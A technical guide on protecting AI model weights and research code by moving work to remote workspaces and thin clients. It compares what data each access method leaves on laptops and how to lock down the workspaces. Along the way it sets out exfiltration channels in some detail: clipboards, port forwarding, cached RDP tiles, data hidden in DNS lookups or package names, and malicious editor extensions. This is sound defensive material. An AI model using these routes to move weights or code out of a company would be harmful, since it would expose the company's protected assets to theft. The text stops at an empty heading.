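# Keeping AI Code and Model Weights off Laptops with Thin Clients and Remote Development Environments

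## The parts of a remote working setup and what it protects

A remote working setup keeps an organisation's files and programs on machines in a data centre and lets staff use them from elsewhere. The device a staff member works at, called the endpoint, serves mainly as a screen and keyboard. A thin client is an endpoint that runs little besides the software for connecting to the remote machine. For a company that builds AI models, the most important files are its source code and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

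Interest in this arrangement comes mostly from the need to protect model weights. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that cost. To run the model, the thief needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

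Suppose a researcher leaves a laptop on a train. Its drive holds a clone of the company's code repository, some saved logins and a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. If the drive is unencrypted, the finder can attach it to another computer and read everything. The clone usually contains the project's whole history as well as its current code, including any password once committed by mistake. The saved logins open company systems until somebody revokes them. Some may be session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, so a thief who can replay one needs no password. The checkpoint is a usable model that no administrator can revoke.

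A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. RAND lists the case under additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. Even excellent protection of the department's main database would not have kept these records from the thief.

If the researcher loses a laptop that only opens remote sessions, the repository and the checkpoint are still in the data centre. The finder gets the hardware, the connection software, the address of the company's login system and any leftover files, such as a screenshot or a downloaded attachment. The finder may also get a live session token, which is more serious. The company can end the session and block the device once it learns of the loss, but an employee who waits a weekend to report it gives the finder two days to use the token. RAND therefore wants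 reporting a lost device to be "very easy and blameless".

### What disk encryption already does

Disk encryption gives much of the same protection without moving any files off the laptop. The laptop encrypts each block of data before writing it to the drive and decrypts it when reading it. The key is protected by a passphrase, a security chip on the motherboard, or both. When the laptop shuts down, the working copy of the key disappears from memory, so a thief who removes the drive finds only scrambled data. RAND calls for 256-bit encryption on every corporate device, and a key of that length is infeasible to guess.

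Disk encryption offers less protection when the laptop is not fully off. A running or sleeping laptop usually has the key in memory, and RAND's catalogue of physical attacks cites 2008 Princeton research on "cold boot" attacks, which recover keys from memory chips. An owner can also be pressured to unlock a device. RAND cites the case of a US-born NASA scientist whom border officers detained until he unlocked his phone. And once the owner has logged in, any program running under that login, including malware, can read the files unencrypted.

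Remote work adds little secrecy if a stolen laptop was properly encrypted and shut down and the thief doesn't have the passphrase. It adds more if the laptop was asleep, or if its owner had to unlock it at a border, since the company can suspend the account during the trip. It also leaves malware no local copy to steal. Security teams may value most that they know what was on the machine. RAND warns of checkpoints left over from training and of temporary copies that a researcher made and forgot. A company cannot track or delete a copy that nobody remembers. Remote work makes such copies rarer on laptops, though they can still build up on servers. Laptops still need encryption to protect saved tokens and stray downloads.

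### One session from keyboard to cluster

When a researcher at home types a command to start a training run, the connection software on the laptop encrypts the keystrokes and sends them to the gateway, the internet-facing system that connects staff to the remote machines. Before it lets anything through, the gateway checks the researcher's identity, typically with a password and a physical security key, and often checks that the company manages the laptop.

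The connection broker sits behind the gateway. It looks up which remote machines the researcher may use, starts one if none is running, and connects the session to it. If the home connection drops, the broker can return the researcher to the same machine with the work still open.

That machine is the remote workspace, the computer or container (an isolated compartment on a shared computer) where the researcher edits and runs code. The workspace may be a virtual desktop, which runs a full desktop remotely and shows it on the endpoint. Or the researcher may use a remote IDE, a code editor whose interface runs on the laptop while files and programs stay on the remote machine. The choice between them determines how much data reaches the laptop.

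A workspace is rarely powerful enough to train a large model, so it sends the job to a scheduler, which queues it for the training cluster, a large group of machines with AI chips. The cluster reads code and data from storage, trains the model, and writes checkpoints back to storage. Log lines and a graph of the training error return by the same route to the researcher's screen. The researcher never needs to look at the weights or have them on the laptop.

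The border between workspace and cluster deserves as much attention as the one between laptop and gateway. If the workspace can open the weights as an ordinary file, anyone who controls the session can copy that file to wherever the workspace can send data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights into "Weight Enclaves", which run only approved and cryptographically signed code and have a physical cap on outbound bandwidth. Ordinary research happens on a wider network around the enclaves, with no connection to the internet. This network can extend to remote offices over encrypted links, but people may use it only from specially constructed, guarded premises. The design, written with the strongest state attackers in mind, therefore rules out working from home on a laptop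 through an internet gateway.

### Weights, code and insights

How well a remote setup works depends heavily on the size of what it protects. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. Uploading two terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer, and a bandwidth cap can slow it further. RAND adds that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so staff can work with a model through an interface that makes copying hard. Weights therefore suit the design very well, and a company can take them off laptops entirely with little loss to researchers.

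Code is far smaller than model weights. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is about two megabytes, which the same connection can upload in a fraction of a second. Programmers also have to read code to work on it, so some of it must be on their screens all day. Remote work removes the complete clone from the laptop, which eliminates the easiest way to lose all the code at once. An attacker could still collect code from a session over weeks, though how much is an open question.

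An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes some that need tens of thousands of lines of code and others, such as a tuning trick, that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. The paper's example of a compact but transformative insight is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, an idea that could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An attacker who learns such a technique doesn't get a finished model and needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can apply it to every model they train afterwards.

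A remote working setup protects insights least. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say defenders should harden the many endpoints where insights turn up and reduce the number of those endpoints. Moving code and documents to remote machines helps reduce the number, but it doesn't protect what a researcher remembers, says at a conference or displays on a screen in a café. The experts in their study ranked approaches to people, including casual conversation, as their top concern. Weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so guarding the weights also indirectly protects a little of the insights.

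### Four threats

The word "theft" covers several situations that call for different defences, and four of them recur in what follows.

Someone who steals a switched-off device gets the drive but no running session. Disk encryption and remote work both protect well against this, and using both leaves the thief with very little.

Malware on a device in use is much harder to deal with, because the legitimate user has already unlocked the disk and passed the gateway's checks. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026) reports that in May 2026 hackers took roughly 3,800 internal code repositories from GitHub, the code-hosting company, after one employee installed a poisoned extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. That is far more code than one person would normally keep on a laptop, so the attackers presumably used the device's access to company servers. The same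 month, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, a poisoned software package let attackers compromise two employee devices at OpenAI and steal credentials from its internal code repositories. Session riding means acting from the user's own device through a session the user has opened, and a company that has moved all its code to remote machines is still exposed to it.

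Remote work creates, or at least increases, the risk of a gateway breach. A lost laptop exposes one person's files and access, but a single flaw in the gateway may expose the whole staff's sessions, because everyone reaches their workspace through it and it has to be accessible from the internet.

A dishonest employee does not need to break in, because the gateway correctly admits them and the workspace shows them exactly the files their job requires. A remote setup can restrict bulk copying and keep a record of it, but it cannot prevent someone from reading a paragraph on the screen and remembering it.

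### RAND's five security levels

These threats are classified by the attacker's position, but the attacker's capability also matters. An intelligence service can do more with a stolen laptop than a pickpocket can. The usual scale for capability comes from RAND's 2024 work on weight theft, which defines five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to the class with the same number.

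| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough means of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources |
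| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

The definitions of the security levels are tentative, and more so at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. Each level applies to one asset at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to insights and note that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

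RAND requires at SL2, a low level on its scale, that weights be kept only on servers and never on local devices such as laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues believe this eliminates whole categories of attack through endpoints. Following this rule alone does not bring a company to SL2, since RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap elsewhere. SL2 also does not cover dishonest employees, whom RAND places in OC3.

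Some AI companies may not have met even this rule as recently as last year. In *Security*, a talk dated May 30, 2025, Lisa Thiergart said that AI companies' weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' hardware and laptops, and that she expected the practice to shrink until weights stay inside data centres (Thiergart, 2025). She had reason to know, because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group behind the draft standard with the enclaves. But she named no company and did not say whether she meant frontier models or the smaller ones that researchers use for experiments, though a full frontier checkpoint would nearly fill or exceed most laptop drives. In the same talk she estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. A company that kept important weights on a researcher's laptop would not yet have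 met all of SL2.

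## What data reaches the laptop under each access method

When a researcher opens a 2,000-line training script (about 80 kilobytes at 40 characters a line) to change one line, how much of it reaches the laptop depends mainly on which machine renders the text. If a server renders it, the laptop receives only images of the lines on screen. If the laptop renders it, the laptop needs the text itself, and most graphical editors fetch the whole file at once.

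Whatever the laptop displays also stays in its memory for a while. Memory empties when the power goes off, but operating systems sometimes copy its contents to disk, where a thief who takes a switched-off laptop could find parts of the script. They move idle data to a swap file when memory runs short, and they save all of memory when the laptop hibernates. After a failure, they may also write a crash dump, which is a snapshot of what a program or the whole system had in memory. Full-disk encryption normally covers all these files.

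### Pixel streaming

In pixel streaming, the editor runs on a virtual desktop in the data centre. The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives compressed images of the screen. The script stays on the server, and the images show the 50 or so lines in view. One uncompressed full-HD image is about 8 megabytes, a hundred times the size of the script, so the display protocol has to compress it heavily.

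Citrix's *Thinwire* documents the default protocol in the company's virtual desktops, which handles text and video differently. Thinwire identifies the parts of the screen that are text or simple graphics and compresses them losslessly with a codec named MDRLE, so those pixels on the laptop match the server's exactly. "RLE" usually stands for run-length encoding, which replaces a row of identical pixels with one colour and a count. This method suits a code editor because most of its window is plain background. Citrix expects the codec to use 10–15% less bandwidth on office work than an older release of its software did.

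Run-length encoding works badly on video, where neighbouring pixels rarely match. If the researcher plays a clip of a simulated robot beside the script, Thinwire encodes that region with a video codec, H.264 or H.265, and keeps the text lossless. These codecs store most frames as changes from other frames and discard detail that viewers are unlikely to notice.

An administrator can also apply the video codec to the entire screen, which suits heavy 3D work. The common 4:2:0 format stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so the image is not exact, and thin coloured letters, such as those in a code editor, can look smeared. The "build to lossless" setting uses the video codec while the screen is changing, then sharpens the image to an exact copy once activity stops. Under either lossless setting, the visible lines are sharp enough for text-recognition software to read, though how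 much code someone could collect that way depends on the data rate.

Some protocols leave part of this image on the laptop's disk. With Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), the laptop keeps pieces of the image it has already received so that they don't have to be sent again. Insinuator's *Jigsaw RDPuzzle* (2025), an account by incident responders, explains that the standard Windows client stores this cache on disk by default and reuses it in later sessions. The cache holds uncompressed tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, in files of up to 100 megabytes. On a lab machine, the responders extracted 6,418 tiles, enough to cover a full-HD screen about 12 times. At a common font size, one tile shows three or four lines of roughly eight characters each.

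The tiles don't record where on the screen they belonged, when they arrived or which session they came from, so an investigator has to fit them together largely by hand, using free tools from the French and German cybersecurity agencies. In real incidents, the Insinuator team rebuilt a complete terminal window and recovered the web address of a file an attacker had downloaded. They warn that an unlucky investigator may find only fragments of wallpaper. A thief probably couldn't recover the whole training script this way, but a password or a short table of training settings fits on a few tiles. With persistent caching switched off, the RDP client keeps the tiles in memory and doesn't reuse them after the session ends.

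Citrix has a similar disk cache, which by default turns on when the connection is slower than 3 megabits per second. According to Citrix's *Caching policy settings*, the cache works only in a legacy graphics mode on current server software, and the Thinwire documentation describes that mode as unsupported. Older Citrix clients also saved a connection file to disk that could contain the server's name. Citrix recommends version 2112.1 or later, which keeps the file in memory.

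Replacing the laptop with a thin client may not remove the cache. Quest's *Bitmap caching can cause problems when enabled for thin clients* describes diskless devices, which have to hold temporary images in memory. But an older manual from IGEL, which makes an operating system for thin clients, includes a setting for the folder that stores Citrix's persistent cache. Buyers should therefore check whether a device has writable storage.

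### A browser-based editor

Codesphere's *Detailed text description* outlines a setup in which the researcher opens the editor in a browser tab while VS Code Server runs in the remote workspace, next to the files. The browser downloads the editor's interface, then requests each file when the researcher opens it. When the researcher opens the 80-kilobyte training script, the browser receives all of it as text, including lines the researcher never scrolls to. When the researcher saves, the browser sends the change back.

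When a user opens a script in a browser-based editor, the script sits in the tab's memory. What the browser writes to disk depends on the product. Most browsers cache the editor's program files, but the server can disable caching for project data. Settings and unsaved edits may go into the browser's local storage, where they survive a restart. The open-source project code-server, which runs VS Code in a browser, keeps the user's data folder on the server instead. Clicking "download" creates an ordinary file on the laptop unless the company blocks that command.

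The browser also keeps records. Velociraptor, a tool for collecting forensic evidence, lists Chrome files to gather from a disk, including the session folder, saved logins and visited links. The cookie that keeps a researcher logged in to the editor is a session token, and it may survive a shutdown. A company can configure a managed browser to delete cookies and site data when it closes, but researchers then have to log in again each morning.

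A browser gives a hostile server far less access to the laptop than a desktop editor does, because it runs each page in a sandbox that normally prevents the page from reading local files or starting programs. But researchers who work in the browser lose some tools. *VS Code Differences* (stikkireddy) reports about 30,000 extensions available for code-server, compared with 50,000 for desktop VS Code. Microsoft's Python and C++ extensions are among those missing, though some of the missing extensions have open-source substitutes.

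### A remote IDE

With a remote IDE, the interface is a desktop program on the laptop. According to Microsoft's *Remote Development FAQ*, the local VS Code editor logs in to the remote machine over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote logins, and installs VS Code Server there. The server runs under the researcher's account and sends its traffic back through the SSH connection.

VS Code then divides its extensions between the two machines. According to Microsoft's *Supporting Remote Development and GitHub Codespaces*, extensions for colour themes, keyboard shortcuts and language grammars run on the laptop. Extensions that need the project's files, such as debuggers and code-completion tools, run on the server. When the researcher opens the training script, the server reads the file and sends its text to the laptop, which displays and colours it. The script itself runs on the server.

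JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA and related editors, uses a similar split. Its *FAQ about remote development* describes a full editor that runs without a display on the server and a smaller program, JetBrains Client, that runs on the laptop. InfoQ's *Remote Development with JetBrains Rider* (2023) explains that the researcher edits in the client, which synchronises the changes with the server. Typing therefore feels immediate even when the connection is slow.

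JetBrains advertises remote development as a way to keep a company's sensitive material only on its own servers. The claim is fair for stored project files, but JetBrains' *Security model* warns that anything the server-side editor loads may pass to the client without further action by the user. Microsoft likewise says no source code needs to be on the local machine. The researcher doesn't need a local clone of the repository, but the laptop's memory still holds the text of every open file.

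That text is most likely to reach the disk through unsaved edits. VS Code regularly backs them up to restore them after a crash, as Microsoft's *Hot Exit in Insiders* (2016) explains. The forensics blogger ogmini (2025) typed a made-up password into a local file, closed VS Code without saving and found the text in the program's backup folder. On a Mac, the backups are in the user's Library folder, according to ajpc500's *Targeting Visual Studio Code For macOS*.

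Those tests used local files, so they don't show what happens to a file on a server. VS Code also keeps earlier versions of edited files, and for remote files these appear to stay off the laptop. *Remote-SSH reconnect triggers mass Undo Create Diff*, a July 2026 bug report for the VS Code derivative Cursor, describes history entries for remote files in a folder on the server. A company can check whether unsaved text is backed up to the laptop by typing a distinctive phrase into a remote file, closing the editor without saving and searching the laptop's disk for the phrase. Until it has done so, it should assume that unsaved text may be on the laptop.

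The editor's own records also survive a shutdown. The troubleshooting post *Fixing VS Code Forgetting Recents, Workspace Trust, and GitHub Sign-In on Windows* describes a local database that can hold recently opened paths, stored secrets and GitHub login state. A path alone can be revealing, for instance if a folder name describes an unpublished training method. Microsoft says VS Code's secret storage always keeps its entries encrypted on the laptop, even for an extension running on the server.

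AI coding assistants also create records. *Lab Notes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code writes session logs to the machine it runs on, and that anyone with access to the user's files can read these logs with basic tools. If the researcher runs the assistant on the laptop, the logs on the laptop may contain parts of the script even though the script is on a server. Running the assistant in the remote workspace keeps the logs there.

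### A plain SSH terminal

Researchers can also log in with SSH and edit in a terminal program such as Vim, which runs entirely on the server. The laptop sends keystrokes, and the server sends back characters and cursor instructions. When the researcher opens the script, Vim sends only the lines that fit in the window, perhaps 2 kilobytes of text. Scrolling through the whole file sends the rest.

The laptop keeps the visible characters in memory and may also keep scrollback, the earlier output a user can scroll up to see. Vim normally uses a separate screen that leaves no scrollback, but a command that prints the whole file can put all 2,000 lines in scrollback. Some terminal programs save scrollback to disk to restore it when the window reopens, and some users turn on session logging. Both are worth disabling on a managed laptop.

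Vim's temporary copy of the file stays on the server because Vim creates it in the same directory as the original, according to Hermes Codex. Emacs can leave more data on the laptop if the researcher runs it there and opens remote files with its Tramp feature. GNU's *Auto-save, File Lock and Backup configuration* explains that if a user keeps all backups in one local folder, backups of remote files may go there too, and it gives a setting that keeps those backups on the remote machine.

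Plain SSH leaves little data on the laptop if the researcher uses it only to edit files on the server. The same login often also lets the researcher download a file with one command, using standard tools such as scp. An administrator can disable the file-transfer service, but anyone with a full command line can still print a file to the screen and save the output. Without separate limits on what leaves the server, the amount of data that reaches the laptop depends on the user's habits.

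### A synced workspace

A synced workspace keeps matching copies of the project on the laptop and the remote machine. Tools such as Mutagen or Unison first copy the whole project, then transfer changes when a file is edited on either machine. The researcher edits the training script on the laptop's disk, and the saved change reaches the server moments later. Editing is fast and can continue when the network fails.

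The laptop stores the full script and usually the files around it, and they remain there after a shutdown. Backup software may also copy them elsewhere. If the laptop is stolen, only disk encryption protects the files, as with an ordinary clone. The cloud copy helps with computing power and recovering lost work, but it doesn't keep the code secret.

Exclusion rules can reduce what the sync tool copies to the laptop, for example by skipping data and output folders, but they can fail without anyone noticing. If a researcher saves a checkpoint under a new folder name, the tool may copy it to the laptop, which would break RAND's SL2 rule that weights stay on servers. Syncing only from the laptop to the server prevents this, but the code remains on the laptop.

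Local copies also change where project code runs. Some projects contain instructions that an editor executes when someone opens the folder. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) quotes a VS Code developer as saying that running code from an opened folder is inherent to features such as compilation and testing. The main protection is a warning prompt where the user indicates whether they trust the folder's authors. A researcher who trusts a malicious project in a synced workspace may run its code on the laptop, whereas a remote IDE would normally run it on the server.

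### Channels that bypass the split

The descriptions above cover how the script travels when the researcher edits it, but most products also have convenience features that can send the same file to the laptop another way. Citrix says its Windows client can connect a session to devices including printers, USB devices, webcams, microphones and the laptop's own drives. A company that uses pixel streaming but leaves all of these features on may get little protection from it.

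The clipboard is the easiest channel to overlook. If a virtual desktop shares its clipboard with the laptop, a researcher can copy a 2,000-line file and paste its contents into a local file within seconds. Clipboard managers may also save a copy to disk. Citrix and Microsoft offer policies that block copying from the session to the laptop but still allow text to be pasted into the session. Such a rule is harder to apply in a remote IDE. VS Code's clipboard interface always uses the laptop's clipboard, even when a remote extension calls it, and JetBrains transfers clipboard contents only when the user copies or pastes.

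Drive redirection makes a folder on the laptop appear inside the virtual desktop, and USB redirection does much the same for a memory stick. Users can copy both scripts and model checkpoints through either one, limited mainly by connection speed. Printing can produce a PDF on the laptop, and the operating system may briefly store the print job on disk. Browser content redirection saves server capacity by having the laptop fetch and draw a web page that appears to be open in the virtual desktop. An internal wiki opened this way may leave data in the laptop's own browser.

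Port forwarding makes a program on the remote machine available as if it were running on the laptop. Researchers rely on it to view dashboards in a local browser. For example, a tool that plots training error might listen on port 6006 of the remote machine. VS Code can forward such a port automatically when an extension opens a local web address, even if a firewall blocks the port from outside. A researcher can also start a simple file server in the workspace and download everything it offers through a forwarded port.

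JetBrains' *Security model* describes a setting that disables port forwarding, which is on by default, for one user or the whole system. An administrator changes it on the remote host, where a laptop user without administrator rights should be unable to undo it. VS Code is harder to restrict at the SSH level, because turning off forwarding at the SSH server can break Remote-SSH altogether. In *How to connect VSCode remote development to a Fly machine?*, a user could log in over SSH, but the editor failed with a message that TCP port forwarding might be disabled. Even with forwarding off at the server, a user with a full command line can often run their own forwarding program.

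Login credentials can expose code indirectly. SSH users commonly keep a private key in a folder on the laptop, as Microsoft's *Remote Development Tips and Tricks* describes, and that key may give access to the machine that holds the source code. A hardware security key avoids storing a usable copy of the private key on the disk.

Agent forwarding lets the remote machine use the laptop's key without receiving a copy. When the researcher fetches code from a repository server, the remote machine sends a login challenge to the laptop, where a program called the SSH agent signs it. This avoids leaving private keys in every workspace. However, anyone who controls the remote machine can request signatures while the connection is open and use them to log in elsewhere as the researcher. JetBrains has a setting to enable agent forwarding. In *SSH Agent Forwarding broken*, a forum user reports that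 VS Code connected a development container to the key agent on a Windows laptop. It is safer to give each workspace a short-lived credential for only the few repositories it needs.

The company should enforce these restrictions on the remote side wherever the product allows it. A setting on the laptop prevents accidents, but a user or malware with administrator rights can reverse it. The company should also set a rule for crash reports on both machines. JetBrains warns users that the logs they collect for its support staff may contain sensitive data, and a crash dump from the editor could contain part of an open file.

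### What each side of a remote IDE can do to the other

Running untrusted code in a remote workspace can put the laptop at risk if the developer connects with VS Code. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote* extension page warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the local one, and advises users to connect only to machines they trust. Companies often miss this risk because they think of the remote workspace as sealed off.

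Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes a security test in which a team broke into a supposedly isolated server that a developer was working on through Cursor. The team found that a malicious extension on the server could make the developer's editor open a terminal on the laptop and run a command in it. According to Calif, this works with the default settings of both Cursor and VS Code. The team recommends that the editor ask for approval before a remote extension opens or types into a local terminal. It considers monitoring the server's extension folder a weak substitute, because an attacker who fully controls the server can get around it.

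This matters for AI companies partly because researchers now run coding agents in remote workspaces to keep the agents' mistakes off their laptops. The separation contains ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, but it protects the laptop much less if an agent installs malicious software that then attacks the editor connection.

The laptop also has extensive control over the server. *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a post by the hosting company Fly.io, reports that the component VS Code installs on the remote machine can browse the file system, edit arbitrary files, start command lines and keep itself running. The post contrasts this with Tramp, which mostly uses commands already on the server. A researcher with an SSH login can already do most of these things, but VS Code installs a ready-made tool for doing them, which anyone who controls the editor can use.

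VPNCentral's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* reports a 2026 disclosure in which a researcher used a compromised laptop to change what Remote-SSH ran on the server. The researcher demonstrated this on local servers and on machines rented from Microsoft and Amazon. The attacker didn't need separate cloud credentials and could wait for the developer to connect.

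Extensions on the laptop deserve particular care because they can read local files. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023) found serious flaws in two Microsoft extensions, each of which could have let an attacker steal all of a user's local files. The GitHub breach of May 2026 began with a malicious release of an extension. Vivian Voss identifies it as version 18.95.0 of Nx Console and says that it collected credentials, which the attackers used to clone repositories the affected employee was allowed to read. Allowing only approved extensions, and delaying new versions before they reach staff, would reduce this risk on both the laptop and the remote machine.

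JetBrains asks the user before opening an arbitrary link on the laptop or letting the server connect to a local port, though it notes that some forwarding, including GitHub authorisation, can happen in the background. Pixel streaming normally gives a hostile server fewer ways to attack the laptop, because the client mainly decodes images and sends input. The server would need a redirected device or a flaw in the client. If the company has mapped the laptop's drive into the session, the server may be able to read and write the files on it directly.

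### Choosing a method

The table assumes default or common settings and a user who doesn't deliberately download anything. Swap files, hibernation and crash dumps can also save traces of whatever is in the laptop's memory to its disk.

| Method | What crosses the network when the script opens | What the laptop holds in memory | What may remain on disk after shutdown | What a hostile server can do to the laptop |
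|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel streaming | Images of the visible lines | Current screen and recent image pieces | Image tiles with RDP; normally no image cache with current Citrix | Little, without a client flaw or redirected device |
| Browser-based editor | Usually the whole file as text | Full text of open files | Login cookies, site data, possibly unsaved edits | Little, unless it escapes the browser's sandbox |
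| Remote IDE | Usually the whole file as text | Full text of open files | Recent paths, stored secrets, SSH keys, possibly unsaved edits | Potentially run commands |
| Plain SSH terminal | Characters of the visible lines | Visible text and scrollback | SSH keys, sometimes scrollback or session logs | Little, without a terminal flaw; use the SSH key if the agent is forwarded |
| Synced workspace | Little, because the file is already local | Full text of open files | The whole synced project | Send files that local tools may run |

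A company should choose an access method based on the most sensitive file the workspace can reach, even if the researcher rarely opens it, because anyone who controls the session can open that file too.

None of the five methods should let a laptop session read an important model's weights as a file. If someone has to inspect the weights directly, the most suitable method is pixel streaming to a device without storage, with the clipboard, drives, USB and printing disabled.

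Pixel streaming also makes sense for code that contains the company's most valuable algorithmic insights. The company should block copying out of the session and turn off any disk cache. For ordinary research code, a browser-based editor or a remote IDE on an encrypted, managed laptop is a reasonable compromise. The browser-based editor is better if the workspace runs untrusted code or AI agents, and the remote IDE is better if researchers depend on extensions the browser version lacks. Plain SSH should be treated like the remote IDE, because a user with a command line can usually copy whatever the account can read.

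A synced workspace is suitable only for code that the company would allow on a laptop anyway, such as a project it plans to publish. Teams that handle several kinds of material can use a separate workspace for each, so the account that syncs a public code library cannot access the private training code.

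## Setting up the remote workspace where code is kept

When a company moves its code off laptops, the remote workspace becomes a target for attackers. An administrator might recreate a researcher's old laptop on a server, with a clone of every repository, a cloud login that never expires and unrestricted internet access. Malware in that workspace could then do everything it could have done on the laptop, and faster. Uploading two terabytes of weights takes 44 hours over a home connection, but would take about 27 minutes from a data centre at 10 gigabits per second.

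The workspace therefore needs limits that few companies would impose on a laptop. It makes sense to start with the remote machine, because the later controls depend on it.

### A separate machine built from a reviewed image

Each person should have a separate workspace for each sensitive project. If ten researchers share a server, a malicious package that one of them installs may be able to read the others' files.

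How well the separation holds depends on the technology. Containers on the same server share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw may let a program in one container take over the whole server. Virtual machines each have their own kernel and run on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among them. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends full virtualisation for AI agents that run code. It rates gVisor, which gives containers their own kernel layer, above ordinary containers but says it may be weaker than a virtual machine. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says the company used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks.

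Every workspace starts from an image, a saved copy of an operating system with its tools and settings. The company should define the image in code and have a second person review each change. It can then replace old workspaces instead of repairing them. NVIDIA suggests replacing virtual machines weekly, because old ones collect cached credentials and code from earlier projects. At SL3, RAND also recommends keeping a read-only "gold image" of all software that protects the weights and frequently comparing the running copies with it. A mismatch may result from a break-in or a mistake, and either one weakens the system.

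Rebuilding a workspace removes malware only from the parts it replaces. Researchers need their projects to survive a rebuild, so those go on a separate disk. If that disk also holds the scripts that run whenever someone opens a command line, malware can add itself to them and return after every rebuild. Those scripts should come from the workspace image or a reviewed repository instead. A rebuild still won't remove any malicious code in the project files.

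### Short-lived credentials and limited repository access

A workspace needs credentials to fetch code and submit training jobs. A credential broker can verify who is asking and issue a short-lived token, such as one that works for an hour on two named repositories.

The same principle applies to people's permissions. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that nobody have persistent access to production-critical environments. Staff would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. OpenAI described an internal service, AccessManager, that sends each request to designated approvers. Permissions for sensitive resources lapse unless someone renews them.

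Short-lived tokens offer little protection against session riding, because malware in an open workspace can request a new token just as the user would. The damage then depends on how much the user is allowed to read. In the GitHub breach, an account that could read only 40 repositories would have exposed about 1% of what the attackers took.

Companies often grant too much access because a broad role is easier to find and approve than a narrow one. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles when staff searched for a resource. A person still had to choose the role, and some roles needed further approval, which guarded against bad suggestions.

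### Outbound traffic

A firewall should block all outbound connections from workspaces that hold private code, except those on an approved list. It has to run outside the workspace, in the network or the hypervisor. Researchers often have administrator rights on their own workspace, and malware with the same rights could turn off a firewall running there.

OpenAI described such a policy for its research environment in 2024. It kept the list short by connecting to cloud services over private network links instead of the public internet. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers can answer DNS lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into a network address, because attackers can hide data in the names they look up.

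Even a short list of allowed sites can let files out if it includes a public code-hosting site or a cloud storage service, because malware can upload to the attacker's account there as easily as a researcher can upload to the company's. To prevent this, the company can send the traffic through a proxy that checks the account as well as the site, or use a private link that reaches only its own storage.

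Few companies know every connection their research depends on. Anthropic said in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security measures that limiting the rate of outbound data had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems. A company about to block traffic by default can likewise expect to find connections it didn't know about. Spending a few weeks logging what the firewall would block, before turning blocking on, should prevent most of the disruption.

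The firewall should also separate workspaces from each other and from internal systems they don't need. Otherwise an attacker in a workspace without internet access may reach the internet through another machine.

### Package mirrors

Researchers often install public software packages, so a workspace without internet access needs another way to get them. This is usually a package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of approved packages. Only the mirror downloads from public sources, and workspaces download from the mirror.

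This gives the company a single place to inspect software. It can verify signatures, scan for known flaws and hold back each new release for several days in case someone else discovers that it is malicious. A delay might have kept out a poisoned package like the one that affected OpenAI in May 2026. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, with a person checking them.

The package mirror is exposed because it connects to both the internet and the workspaces. It should fetch packages only from a fixed list, accept no uploads from workspaces and have no access to the company's code. If it looks up any package name a workspace requests, malware could send data out by encoding it in the names, much as it could with DNS queries.

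### Getting files out

Researchers have legitimate reasons to take files out of the workspace, such as sending a plot to a conference or a code sample to a partner. If they have no approved way to do this, they will look for unapproved ones. The workspace should have an outbox folder, and a separate service should release files from it after review. The company also has to disable clipboard and drive redirection, or people will bypass the outbox.

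The release service first checks the file's size and type and searches it for passwords and private code. A reviewer who knows the project then looks at the file and the stated reason for sending it. The service sends exactly the file the reviewer approved and keeps a copy, so investigators can later see what it sent.

Reviewers can judge a page of text or a graph fairly well, but not a compressed archive or a large binary file, so the service should accept only a few simple formats. Even an ordinary image can contain hidden data, so the service should also redraw images before releasing them, which removes most of that data. A determined employee could still disguise a valuable idea as an innocent paragraph.

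### Logging

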